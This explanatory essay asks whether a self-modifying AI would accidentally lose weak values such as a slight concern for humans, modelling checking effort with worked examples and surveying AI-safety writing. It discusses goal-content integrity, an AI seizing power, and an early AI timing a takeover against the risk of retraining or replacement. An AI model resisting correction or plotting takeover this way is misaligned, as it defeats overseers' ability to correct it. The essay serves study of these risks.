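# Would a self-modifying AI lose its weakest values by accident?

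## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

A self-modifying AI is a system that can change its own code, parameters or design, or build a successor. Writers on AI safety have argued since at least 2007 that such a system, if it pursues goals, would try to keep them intact from one version to the next. Checking that each goal has survived takes time and computing power, and the system has limited amounts of both. If it uses them where the most is at stake, its lowest-priority goals get the least protection, and errors in those goals are the most likely to go unnoticed. The AI could then lose its weakest values without deciding to give them up.

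People are interested in this problem mostly because of one weak value, a slight concern for human beings. An AI that had taken control of the world might have this concern even if it mainly wanted other things. Some researchers think the concern would be enough to keep people alive if it lasted.

### The terms

An AI might want to compute as many digits of pi as it can and also have a slight wish that humans do well. Both would be *terminal values*, things an agent wants for their own sake rather than as a means to something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the difference with orange juice in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who like the taste value the juice terminally, but they value opening the car door on the way to buy it only because it helps them get to the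 shop.

A *utility function* is the rule by which an agent scores possible outcomes. The pi agent's could look like this:

U = S × [(1 − w) × D + w × H]

D measures success with the digits and H measures how well humans do, each on a scale from 0 to 1. S is the total utility within the agent's reach. The *weight* of the wish, w, is the share of that total that depends on it. A *weak value* is a terminal value with a very small weight, such as a millionth or a trillionth. The *stake*, w times S, is what the agent would lose, by its own present values, if a value disappeared. If S is a trillion units, the stake is a million units for a weight of a millionth and one unit for a weight of a trillionth.

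It is easy to confuse a value's weight with its share of resources, a mistake that a commenter on the forum LessWrong complained about in *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*. Suppose that looking after humans takes a fraction c of everything the agent owns, and that the number of digits of pi grows in proportion to the resources used on them. By looking after humans, the agent gives up (1 − w) × c × S and gains w × S, so doing so is worthwhile whenever w is larger than roughly c. If w is a millionth and c is a billionth, the agent gains about a thousand times what it gives up. It uses only a billionth of its resources on humans, because using more would add nothing. If w is a trillionth and c is the same, it uses nothing on humans, although it does care about them.

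A *rewrite* is one change that an agent makes to its own code, parameters or design, or one replacement of itself by a successor. *Checking effort* is the time and computation that the agent uses, and the delay it accepts, to make sure that a value survives a rewrite. *Accidental loss* happens when a value disappears or is distorted without the agent choosing this, and the agent would have prevented it if it could have done so without giving anything up. Distortion counts as loss because a wish that humans do well could turn into a wish that humans report doing well, and the original value would then be gone even though something with a similar name remained.

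### Why an agent would guard its goals

The argument that an AI would protect its goals goes back to a series of talks and papers by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. An agent chooses its actions by its present utility function. A future version with a different utility function would choose actions that the present one rates poorly, and would keep doing so for as long as it ran. The present agent would judge that a disaster, so it has a reason to prevent it. The argument covered accidental changes from the start. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) said that a self-improving system would guard its utility function against interference by outsiders and against being "accidentally mutated".

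Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which made the argument well known, presented goal protection as a tendency of almost all advanced systems, whatever their goals. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained why rewrites in particular call for care. A faster algorithm benefits a system for the rest of its existence, which gives it a strong reason to rewrite itself, but a change that subtly alters its goals does harm for just as long. He therefore expected such systems to study themselves in detail and deliberate carefully before changing anything. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he called the utility function a system's most precious part. His example was a chess-playing robot that would resist any attempt to make it like checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

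In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this tendency its usual name, *goal-content integrity*. A goal-directed agent tends to keep its present goals from being changed, he argued, because it would be less likely to achieve them if its goals changed. This applies only to final goals (his term for terminal values), since an agent will drop or replace its subgoals all the time as it learns. Bostrom thought goal-content integrity was in a sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself or move to another machine has little reason to preserve any one copy, so long as some future agent pursues the same goals.

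These arguments are informal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out conditions under which the arguments hold for idealised agents. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) showed that agents that are less than perfectly rational may modify themselves and then achieve much less of their original goals than they could have.

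Omohundro's reasoning applies to weak values too. If the pi agent gives human welfare a weight of a millionth, it would lose up to a millionth of everything it could achieve by dropping that value, so it has a reason to keep it. But the smaller the weight, the weaker that reason is.

### How rationing comes in

Omohundro's 2007 talk also contained a general rule for dividing scarce resources, which he named the "resource balance principle". He began with two programs that share a fixed amount of memory. Each runs faster with more memory, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. Write T₁(m₁) and T₂(m₂) for their running times when they have m₁ and m₂ units. To make T₁ + T₂ as small as possible while m₁ + m₂ stays fixed, the designer has to reach the point where

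T₁′(m₁) = T₂′(m₂),

that is, where one more unit of memory would speed up either program by the same amount. At any other division, moving a unit from one program to the other would save time overall. Omohundro compared this to a piston between two gases, which slides until the pressures are equal.

The same reasoning holds for anything a system can divide among its parts. Omohundro applied it to compilation time, learning time, the sizes of hearts and lungs, and language, where common ideas get short words and words for rarer ideas drop out of use. He also applied it to how accurately to perform each computation and how much effort to put into proving each theorem. These last two matter more here because, to make sure that a value survives a rewrite, the agent either predicts how the new version will behave, to some degree of accuracy, or tries to prove something about it.

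So the principle applies to checking. Suppose that one more hour of checking would cut the chance of losing a value by one percentage point. That hour saves the agent almost a hundredth of S if spent on the digits of pi, but only a hundredth of a millionth of S if spent on the wish about humans. A balanced agent therefore keeps checking the digits until further checking there is about a million times less productive than a first hour on the humans would be. How much time is left for the humans depends on how fast the returns to checking fall off, and there is an exact formula for this.

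Omohundro did not draw this conclusion. His 2013 post discusses the resource balance principle and the protection of the utility function a few paragraphs apart. He treats the utility function as a single object to protect and does not ask how to divide that protection among its parts.

In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on testing for ever whether there really are 32, as long as it had no better use for its resources, even though each test would add a little less assurance than the last. Such an agent would check its weakest value as thoroughly as its strongest. The pi agent does have a better use for its resources, because every hour it spends checking delays its switch to a version that computes digits faster.

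### The argument in steps

No published work appears to state the whole argument. The argument combines Omohundro's rule for dividing resources with the goal protection that he and Bostrom described, and adds the possibility of error.

1. Checking that a value has survived a rewrite is costly: it uses time, computation or delay that the agent could put to other uses. This is least secure if values can share protection. Could one safeguard, such as a comparison of the whole utility function with a stored copy, protect every value at once for the price of one check?

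2. Effort follows the stake. An agent that allocates its checking sensibly puts it where it prevents the largest expected loss. How much checking a rational agent would give a weak value is a matter for calculation, and other systems that ration error-checking offer a comparison from outside AI.

3. Weak values therefore get less checking than strong ones. Less might still be plenty. If S is astronomically large, even a trillionth of it could be worth careful work. Less might also be none, if the agent relies on a test of overall performance. Such a test has a *tolerance*, the largest fall in measured performance that it lets pass, and the loss of a weak value might cause a smaller fall than that.

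4. Errors accumulate over rewrites. A value has to come through every one of them, and passing one check is no guarantee for the next: *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that when a new version takes over the choice of successors, guarantees established for the old one need checking again. What many rewrites do to a weak value depends on the error rate at each and on whether later versions can repair the damage.

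5. So weak values are the likeliest casualties of accident. Evidence on this could come from trained AI models, if they lose minor behaviours first when developers modify them, and from AI agents that already rewrite parts of themselves.

The conclusion is only that an agent's weak values are more likely to be lost than its other values. This would be true of an agent that lost its weak values within a week, and also of one that kept all its values for a billion years but was slightly more likely to lose the weak ones. Only the first case would be of much practical concern.

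The ranking also assumes that all values are about equally hard to check, but they need not be. "Compute digits of pi" is short and precise, while "humans do well" needs a long explanation, so the pi agent's weak value is also the one that an error could more easily distort without anybody noticing. An agent with the opposite weights, devoted to human welfare but with a slight taste for digits of pi, might well damage its main goal first, because that goal is much harder to check.

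### Why a very weak value might matter

An AI that controlled the solar system could keep humanity alive by giving up a tiny share of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, put the share that falls on Earth at about 4.5 parts in ten billion, and compared asking for it to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. He argued that a superintelligence that places no value on humans will not give up even that much light, just as the rich man keeps his $77 unless he wants to spend it on you. On this view, humanity's survival depends on whether the AI values humans at all, so losing that value by accident would do as much harm as failing to instil it in the first place.

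Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, reached similar figures by a different method. Keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, which he estimated would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping them only as digital copies might use closer to a trillionth of those resources. He thought it perhaps 85% likely that AIs that had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either from their own preferences or because other parties would compensate them for it.

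The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the case for such preferences in an online exchange with Soares. He thought an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on letting humans live as they like could leave them reasonably well off, and that this much kindness was not far-fetched. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone can study, and he estimated that they would give well over a millionth of their resources to the preferences of weaker creatures. Minds with many jumbled preferences have many chances to include a kind one. And since a tiny amount of kindness uses almost none of its owner's resources, there is hardly any selection pressure against it.

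If a preference has too little effect for selection to remove it, selection won't protect it from accidental loss either. Similarly, an agent deciding what to check may find that a preference this weak isn't worth the effort.

Soares granted that a trillionth of an AI's resources, spent in exactly the right way, would give living humans a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that the AI would care about humans in that way. It might satisfy human preferences by granting wishes that only the most careful people would survive. He also questioned whether it would let a baby grow up. He doubted that even humans are kind in the required sense, because if they had power over a young alien species, they would probably try to teach it friendship before giving it what it wanted. Christiano replied that ordinary kindness is more robust than this, because someone who tries to help and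 finds the help unwelcome tries something else. During the exchange, Soares moved slightly towards thinking that an AI might keep humans and warp them instead of killing them.

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the doubt in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's supplement. It lists ways a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong. For example, an AI that counts all animals as people might create a paradise for nematodes. In a footnote, they add that even if an AI did pick up such a preference, they mostly would not expect it to survive once the AI began to reflect on and modify itself.

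They expect this mostly because an AI might choose to change its values. An AI might notice that its curiosity is only a rough stand-in for calculating the value of information, and replace it with the calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares think that seeds of kindness are liable to be "ripped out" at the same stage. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* they write that progress in instilling humane goals might be undone in an afternoon if the AI concludes that on balance it would rather have others. Bostrom gives another example of deliberate removal, in which an agent deletes part of its utility function because storing it takes more resources than the slim chance of ever needing it justifies. A loss is accidental when an error removes a value the agent would rather have kept.

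Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to describing an accidental loss of values in the supplement, where they remark that self-modification is another point at which complications can compound, so small twists in an AI's early thinking could determine which of its preferences win out. They do not suggest that the weakest preferences are most exposed to this.

Greenblatt comes closer on that point. He lists mistakes and a limited capacity to pursue small sources of value among the reasons a small motive might fail to save anyone. He observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of very minor priorities that need very few resources and are unconnected with their other work. He judged it plausible but unlikely that an AI would care slightly about humans, know that it did, and never get round to acting on it. The AI he describes neglects a wish it still has and could act on later.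 A faulty rewrite would remove the wish itself, and the new version would have no reason of its own to restore it.

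## How much checking would a rational agent give a weak value?

If checking used no time or computation, a value's weight would not affect how thoroughly a rational agent checked it. The pi agent would check its wish about humans as thoroughly as its wish about the digits, and would lose either only to an error that no amount of checking could find.

When checking uses resources, a value's weight affects how much checking a rational agent would give it. A small model can illustrate roughly how much, but its numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have published it for the values of an AI. Researchers have used the same mathematics for other problems, including searches for hidden targets, software testing, data compression and human attention.

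### A model of costly checking

Suppose that a rewrite has a chance p₀ of destroying a particular value if the agent does no checking. After an amount of checking effort e, the chance is

p = p₀ × exp(−k × e).

The constant k measures how well checking works. Each additional 1/k units of effort divide the remaining chance by about 2.7. The formula is exact if the agent inspects the new version repeatedly and each inspection has the same independent chance q of catching the error. After n inspections, the chance that none has caught the error is (1 − q)ⁿ, which equals exp(−k × n) when k is −ln(1 − q). Pierce (1978), in *A New Look at the Relation Between Information Theory and Search Theory*, made the same assumption about a search for a target hidden in one of several places, with a fixed amount of effort to divide among the places.

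Let each unit of effort cost the agent c, measured in the same units as S. For each value, the agent then chooses e to minimise

w × S × p₀ × exp(−k × e) + c × e.

The first term is the expected loss from error, and the second is the price of checking. The total is smallest when one more unit of effort would save exactly as much as it costs, which is Omohundro's balance condition applied to checking:

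k × w × S × p = c.

So the chance of loss that remains when the agent stops checking is

p = c / (k × w × S).

This is inversely proportional to the weight. If one value has a thousandth of the weight of another, it is a thousand times as likely to be lost. To get the chance down to this level, the agent uses an effort of

e = (1/k) × ln(k × w × S × p₀ / c).

The agent expects to lose w × S × p₀ if it does no checking, and it gives up c/k to divide the risk by 2.7. If the expected loss is smaller than c/k, the logarithm is negative. Effort cannot be negative, so the agent does no checking for a value below this threshold, and the chance of loss stays at p₀.

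### An example with four values

Suppose the pi agent has two more values, a liking for prime numbers and a slight preference for tidy records, and that p₀ is 0.1 for each of its four values and c/k is a millionth of S. The table shows what the agent would do in a single rewrite.

| Value | Weight (about) | Effort, in units of 1/k | Chance of loss | Expected loss, in millionths of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
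| Digits of pi | 0.9 | 11.4 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| Prime numbers | 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Tidy records | 0.0001 | 2.3 | 1% | 1 |
| Human welfare | 0.000001 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |

The agent's checking effort depends on the logarithm of a value's weight, so it falls slowly as the weight falls. The digits get only about five times as much checking as the tidy records, yet the records are about 9,000 times as likely to be lost. If each check of the new version caught half of the remaining errors, the agent would check about 16 times for errors affecting the digits, 13 times for the primes, three times for the records and never for human welfare.

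An agent that seems to reduce its checking of minor values only a little can therefore expose them to much greater risk. But checking them more thoroughly would make it lose more than it saved. To check human welfare as thoroughly as the digits, it would have to give up 11.4 millionths of S, and it would save at most a tenth of a millionth. Even for the tidy records, it would give up about nine times what it saved.

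The threshold in this example is a weight of a hundred-thousandth, ten times the weight of human welfare. The chance of losing a value below the threshold depends only on how error-prone the rewrite is, but p₀ drops out of the formula for values above it, because the agent checks more when the rewrite is riskier. If p₀ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the digits, the primes and the records would be exactly as safe as before, while the chance of losing the agent's concern for human welfare would rise from 10% to 50%. The agent would still not check that concern, because even if the rewrite were certain to destroy it, the loss would be a millionth of S, and the first bit of checking would protect no more value than it used up.

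Easier checking would make every value safer, but some would remain much safer than others. If checking took a thousandth of the effort, human welfare would rise above the threshold and its chance of loss would drop to 0.1%, but it would still be 900,000 times as likely to be lost as the digits. How close a real agent would come to any of these figures depends on how large S is relative to c, and S could be enormous.

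### Values that are harder to check

The example assumes that every value is equally easy to check. If errors affecting one value are harder to find, k is smaller for that value, which raises both the chance of loss and the threshold. If k were ten times smaller for the tidy records, the agent would stop checking them, and their chance of loss would rise from 1% to 10% even though their weight had not changed.

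Software testing has a very similar problem. A manager has a fixed number of hours to divide among the modules of a program. Huang, Lo and colleagues (2002), in *Optimal Allocation of Testing Resources for Modular Software Systems*, looked for the division that minimises the sum, over all modules, of

v × a × exp(−r × W),

where v is the importance of removing a fault from the module, a is the number of faults it is expected to contain, r is the rate at which testing finds them, and W is the testing effort it gets. There is no price per hour here, but every hour spent on one module is unavailable for the others, and this has the same effect as c.

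In the first example, with ten modules, the best plan gave three modules no testing. One of these, module 9, was as important as module 1, which got 6,254 of the roughly 50,000 hours. But module 9 had fewer expected faults, 37 against 89, and testing found them at about a sixth of the rate. In another example with the same total hours, every importance weight was lower, but module 9's had fallen by the smallest proportion, and it got 6,046 hours. So whether a module gets tested depends on its importance relative to the others, multiplied by how many faults it has and how easily testing finds them.

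*Optimal Testing Resource Allocation, and Sensitivity Analysis in Software Development* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) reports that when the expected number of faults in module 1 was raised by 40%, the module's optimal share of testing rose by only 12%. Making the module 40% more important would have had the same effect, because the formula multiplies importance by the number of faults.

The pi agent's wish about humans probably has a low k as well as a tiny weight, because it is much harder to specify than the digits of pi.

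### Other returns to checking

The exponential formula is generous to checking, since each further look is as effective as the last. Checking might become less effective as the easy errors run out. Suppose instead that

p = p₀ / (1 + e)ᵃ,

where a is a positive constant. This is a power law. Minimising the total as before gives a chance of loss proportional to w to the power −a/(a + 1). With a equal to 1, the chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the weight, so a value with a hundredth of the weight is ten times as likely to be lost, and no longer a hundred times.

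If p₀ stays at 0.1 and each unit of effort uses up a millionth of S, the agent puts 299 units into the digits, 99 into the primes, 2.2 into the records and none into human welfare. Their chances of being lost are about 0.03%, 0.1%, 3% and 10%, respectively. The order is the same as before, but the records are now only about a hundred times as likely to be lost as the digits. The gap in effort is far wider, because reducing the risk to the digits now takes much more work.

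Different checks can also miss the same errors. Suppose that the agent's methods can never find one error in a hundred, however long it looks. Then every value has at least a 0.1% chance of loss. If checking has exponential returns for all other errors, the chance of loss is about 0.1% for both the digits and the primes, 1.1% for the records and 10% for human welfare. The strong values are now much less safe than the agent would like, and the gap between them and the weak ones has shrunk from a factor of tens of thousands to about a hundred. The gap shrank because the strong values became less safe, while the risk to human welfare stayed the same because checking wasn't protecting it in the first place.

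### Other prices for checking

Checks might be all-or-nothing, such as a formal proof that the new version still has a certain value. Suppose a proof uses up a millionth of S and rules out every error. The agent carries one out whenever w × p₀ is larger than a millionth, so it proves that the digits, the primes and the records have all survived, and leaves human welfare with its 10% chance of loss. Every value above this threshold is equally safe, whatever its weight, while even a value just below it gets no protection.

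Thousands of facts could bear on almost any decision, from a person's income to interest rates in Hungary, and nobody can think about them all. In *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014), the economist Xavier Gabaix modeled a person who chooses how much attention to give each fact, from 0 (assume it has its usual value) to 1 (take it fully into account). Attention carries a penalty in the model, and Gabaix compared several forms of it. If the penalty is the same for any amount of attention above 0, the person either ignores a fact or takes it fully into account. If the penalty grows in proportion to attention, unimportant facts get none, and above a threshold of importance, attention rises smoothly with importance. If the penalty grows with the square of attention, every fact that matters at all gets some.

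A sacrifice that starts at zero and rises with each unit of checking, as in this last case, would remove the threshold for an agent's values too, because the first bit of checking would require giving up almost nothing. It would do little to protect the weakest value. Suppose that, for each value, the sacrifice required for a further unit of checking starts at zero and rises by a millionth of S with every unit, while k is 1 and p₀ is still 0.1. The agent then gives human welfare about 0.09 units of checking, which lowers the chance of loss from 10% to 9.1%.

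So whether the agent completely ignores its weakest values depends on how checking uses up its resources. But in all these versions, a weaker value is never safer than a stronger one that is equally easy to check.

### The same formula in data compression

Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that deals with how accurately a receiver can reconstruct a signal from a limited number of bits. *Rate Distortion Theory*, a chapter of Cover and Thomas's (1991) textbook on information theory, shows how to divide the bits among several independent signals. Each signal follows a normal distribution, and its variance measures how widely it varies around its average. A receiver who gets no bits about a signal can only guess the average, and the mean squared error of that guess equals the variance. Each bit used on the signal divides the error by four.

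The error therefore falls exponentially with the number of bits, as the chance of loss does with checking in the first model, and the best division of bits has the same form. Signals whose variance is above a common error level get just enough bits to bring their error down to that level, and the others get none. Engineers call this *reverse water-filling*.

Suppose three signals have variances of 16, 4 and 1, and two bits are available to encode each set of readings. Averaged over a long series, the best plan uses one and a half bits on the signal with variance 16 and half a bit on the one with variance 4, which leaves each with an error of 2. The signal with variance 1 gets no bits, and the receiver replaces it with its average. *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) explains that signals with a higher variance contribute more to the overall error, so using bits on them reduces that error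 more.

*Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) shows that when bits are very scarce, only the signal with the largest variance gets any. When bits are plentiful, every signal ends up with the same error. The pi agent would go through the same stages. If c/k were as high as a twentieth of S, it would check only the digits. As c/k fell, it would start checking the primes, then the records and finally human welfare.

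But a signal that gets no bits still exists at the source, and the sender could transmit it later, whereas a rewrite can destroy a value altogether.

### Rational inattention

In *Implications of rational inattention*, the economist Christopher Sims (2003) applied information theory to people who cannot take in everything they could observe. He assumed that their actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. In the theory that grew out of this work, people at least partly choose their ignorance, because they decide what to pay attention to and therefore which mistakes to risk.

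A review by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), *Rational Inattention*, works through the case of a manager who sets a price without knowing the state of the market. Before learning anything, the manager's uncertainty about the market has variance σ². Being wrong costs the manager R times the squared error, and each unit of information costs λ. The variance that remains after the manager has paid the best amount of attention is

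λ / (2 × R),

unless this is larger than σ², in which case the manager does not look at the market at all. This is the formula for the pi agent with other letters. R takes the place of the stake, w × S, λ takes the place of c, and the number 2 takes the place of k. It is also reverse water-filling, and Miao (2019), in *Multivariate LQG Control under Rational Inattention in Continuous Time*, solved a broader class of attention problems by turning them into rate-distortion problems.

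The resemblance shows that the threshold is not specific to one made-up example. It is weaker evidence for the exact inverse proportion, which depends on how the effort of getting information is measured. Maćkowiak and colleagues treat the usual formula, based on Shannon's measure of information, as a benchmark that does not fit every situation. It suits someone who can ask exactly the right question and get an answer, but it is less suitable for someone counting balls on a screen, because telling 49 from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, even when those are the only two possibilities. Looking for a subtle change in a large rewritten program is probably more like counting balls.

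They also expect the theory to work best for decisions people make repeatedly, where they have had time to learn what deserves attention, and less well for sudden, unfamiliar ones. An agent's early rewrites would be unfamiliar, so it would have to guess p₀ and k for each of its values, and it could easily guess wrong.

### The agent's loss and everyone else's

With exponential returns to checking, every value that the agent checks has the same expected loss, c/k. For the pi agent, the digits, the primes and the records each have an expected loss of a millionth of S. Their chances of loss differ by a factor of thousands, but multiplying each chance by the value's weight cancels the difference. (Under the power law, the expected loss from the digits is about a hundred times that from the records, and only the benefit of one more unit of effort is equal.) Human welfare, which gets no checking,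 has the smallest expected loss of the four, a tenth of a millionth of S, so by its own reckoning the agent has the least reason to worry about it.

If the wish about humans did disappear, the people who depended on it could lose everything, but the agent would have no reason to regret its decision. It would be at most a millionth worse off, and with the same information, it would make the same decision again.

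Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a similar situation in hiring. An employer can study an applicant before deciding, but studying takes effort. If the employer's first impression of the applicant's group is good or bad enough, the best policy is to accept or reject the applicant without looking further. On average the employer loses very little by this, less than it saves in effort, but a good applicant from a group with a poor reputation loses the job.

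The employer could at least pay a modest price to look more closely. The pi agent would have to give up 2.3 millionths of S to reduce the chance of losing its wish about humans from 10% to 1%, which is more than twice the wish's total value to it.

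## Could the stakes be so large that even tiny weights are worth checking?

The agent in the example with four values left its wish about humans unchecked because dividing any risk by 2.7 would have used up a millionth of S. If S is enormous, that is an absurd amount to use. An agent that expected to control billions of galaxies would give up thousands of them for a little checking, when a few hours on some computers might have been enough. Even a trillionth of what it could reach would be worth far more to it than everything on Earth, so it might check even its weakest values very carefully.

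Written as a weight, the threshold below which a value gets no checking is

w = c / (k × S × p₀).

If S grows a billionfold while c, k and p₀ stay the same, the threshold falls to a billionth of what it was.

Toby Ord (2021) estimated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that something leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, which contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Suppose that an agent's utility grows with the number of stars it controls, that each unit of checking uses up one star, and that p₀ is 0.1 as before. With the lower star count, the threshold is 10⁻²⁰. The agent would use up about 18 stars to check a value with a weight of a trillionth, which would reduce the chance of losing that value from 10% to one in a billion.

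If checking used only matter or energy, the reply would easily succeed, because no real check would use up a star. But checking also takes time, and the agent loses more by waiting when the stakes are larger. If each day of delay loses it a fixed share of everything within its reach, c is proportional to S, and S cancels out of the formula. The threshold then depends on the size of that share.

### An agent with plenty of time

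Even an agent with no enemies loses something by waiting, because the expansion of space permanently carries distant galaxies out of reach. Ord calculated that the part of the universe that anyone starting from Earth could affect shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year. That is three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second, but a civilisation could wait a million years and lose only about 0.02% of the galaxies. Ord argued that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. These proportions are much the same for spacecraft travelling at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

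Suppose that this is all the pi agent loses by delaying, and that each day of checking divides the chance of an error by 2.7. A loss of one part in 5 billion per year is about 0.55 trillionths per day. With p₀ at 0.1, the threshold is ten times that, or 5.5 trillionths.

The agent would check a value with a weight of a billionth for about five days, leaving a one in 1,800 chance of losing it. It would check its wish about humans, which has a weight of a millionth, for 12 days, leaving a chance of about one in 1.8 million. A trillionth of the stars within reach is still at least a billion stars, but it would not check a value with that weight, because a day's delay would lose the agent more than five times as much as the 10% risk to that value.

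These figures assume that all the checks share the same computers, so each extra day spent on one value delays the rewrite by a day. If the agent had spare computers, it could check its weaker values during the 26 days it spends on the digits, which would use more computing but add no further delay. So a patient agent with plenty of computing would have little reason to neglect even a value with a weight of a trillionth.

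Ord's figure also depends on the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Recent measurements have cast doubt on this. In *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, the physicist Ioannis Gialamas (2026) considered a simple model in which dark energy has recently weakened. With the data and starting assumptions used, the model gave a 93.8% probability that the expansion would eventually reverse and the universe collapse. A collapse would set a deadline, and every year of delay would use up some of the remaining time. But if the deadline were more than 5 billion years away, that year would be less than one part in 5 billion of the time left, a smaller share than the loss in Ord's calculation.

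Ordinary dangers could matter much more. Suppose there is a one in a million chance per year that something destroys the agent while it waits. The expected loss is then 5,000 times the loss from the expansion of space, and the threshold rises to about 27 billionths. If the agent's checks compete for computers, it will ignore a value with a weight of a billionth. In that case, a patient agent will check such a value only if it is also almost perfectly safe.

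### An agent in a hurry

Suppose instead that the agent has a rival, and that each day of delay carries a 1% chance that the rival wins and the agent loses everything. Each day of delay now loses it an expected hundredth of S, about 18 billion times as much as before, so only values with a weight above 0.1 are worth checking. The agent checks the digits of pi for 2.2 days and accepts a 1.1% chance of losing them, because waiting longer would be more dangerous than the remaining errors. It doesn't check the prime numbers, whose weight is just under 0.1, the tidy records or human welfare, so each has a 10% chance of disappearing in this one rewrite.

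The number of galaxies the winner would get makes no difference, because a larger prize makes every value worth more and losing the race worse by the same proportion.

Spare computers would help this agent too. If it could use them to check its wish about humans during the 2.2 days it spends on the digits, the chance of losing the wish would fall from 10% to 1.1%. But an agent in a race could probably use any spare computers to get ahead of its rival.

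An early AI could be in a hurry even without a rival AI. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines one that is still in training and wants something its developers don't. Further training might change its goal as a side effect. The developers might also retrain it deliberately, or abandon it because another model had overtaken it or the board had fired the chief executive. The post suggests that, in deciding when to try to seize power, such an AI would weigh the rate of "goal decay" against how fast its chances of success were improving. The same pressures would affect how long it could spend checking a rewrite. If there were a 10% chance per year that its developers would replace it, the threshold would be a weight of about 0.27%. The post guesses that training would be a greater risk than abandonment, in which case waiting would also endanger the values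 the AI was trying to protect.

An early AI would probably also have little computing power. If dividing the risk by 2.7 took it 100 days instead of one, its threshold would be 100 times as high for the same loss per day of delay. It might also think it had only a one in a thousand chance of ever controlling much. The expected value of S would then be about a thousandth of what it would be if success were certain, but an hour of computing time would be no less useful for other things. A large S therefore protects an agent much less while it is still trying to gain control than after it has succeeded.

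The early rewrites are dangerous for weak values because they come when checking is the greatest burden, and a value lost then will still be missing once the agent is safe and has ample resources. The agent may also judge the risks badly. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* thought that an AI could reason well about the world but poorly about its own values and future selves, because nothing had selected it to reason well about them.

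### Impatience

An agent may also be in a hurry because it prefers to have things sooner, which economists call *discounting*. An agent that discounts at 1% a year counts a benefit about 1% less for each year it has to wait. If a rewrite would improve everything the agent does afterwards, delaying it by a day loses about 0.0027% of S, so only values with a weight above about 0.027% are worth checking. The tidy records, with a weight of 0.01%, are not. A value with a weight of a billionth would get checked only if the discount rate were below four millionths of one per cent a year.

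Discounting also makes S smaller. At 1% a year, a benefit a thousand years away counts less than 1/20,000 as much as the same benefit today. Nearly all of S would come from the first few centuries, when the agent could reach only nearby stars, and the billions of distant galaxies would add almost nothing. So the agent would have less at stake in its weak values, even if checking them used only computing power.

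In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt listed impatience among the reasons a slight wish to keep people alive might not save them. He had in mind an AI that would lose much more than a millionth of what it cares about by waiting a month. He added that most kinds of impatience would make an AI less interested in taking over and more willing to accept a deal with humans.

The table compares these losses from delay, again assuming that checks use computers needed for other work and that each day of checking divides the risk by 2.7.

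| Cost of delay | Share of S lost per day | Smallest weight checked | Chance of losing the wish about humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion of space only | 0.55 trillionths | 5.5 trillionths | 0.00005% |
| A millionth of S per month | 33 billionths | 330 billionths | 3.3% |
| Discounting at 1% a year | 0.0027% | 0.027% | 10% |
| 10% yearly chance of replacement | 0.027% | 0.27% | 10% |
| 1% daily chance that a rival wins | 1% | 10% | 10% |

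A weight of a millionth is enough in the first two cases and far too small in the others.

### Values that stay the same size

The calculations so far have kept each value's weight fixed while S grew. That assumption suits a value that grows with resources, such as a wish for as many happy people as possible. An agent with a thousand times as many stars could house a thousand times as many people, so the wish would still be the same share of a larger total.

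A wish for the people now on Earth to do well is different, because a few planets would be enough to satisfy it. If the value the agent gets from its main goal keeps growing with resources, this wish becomes a smaller part of the total value as more stars come within reach.

A commenter on the Redwood Research notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of value when a human dies and gains 1,000 when it uses a star. Killing everyone would lose it 8 billion units, the value of 8 million stars. The commenter thought this AI would slow its expansion slightly to keep people alive. But if it could reach 10²¹ stars, its concern for humans would have a weight of only about eight quadrillionths, far below even the patient agent's threshold. At Ord's rate, it would lose 8 million stars in about 20 minutes of delay. If the AI could never leave a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the same concern would have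 a weight of about 0.00008. For a value of this kind, a larger universe therefore weakens the large-stakes reply, as long as checking delays the AI's expansion.

An agent that did not know how large the universe was might balance the two kinds of value differently. The post *Beyond Astronomical Waste* discusses someone who is partly a total utilitarian, and so partly wants the greatest possible total welfare. They might reason that their utilitarian side should have traded away influence in a universe as small as ours for influence in much larger ones, and should now act as if it had made that deal. If an AI reasoned this way, its values that grow with resources would lose some influence here, and those that need few resources to satisfy could gain it. However, the post says that a total utilitarian might reject the argument.

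### Which weights matter to humans

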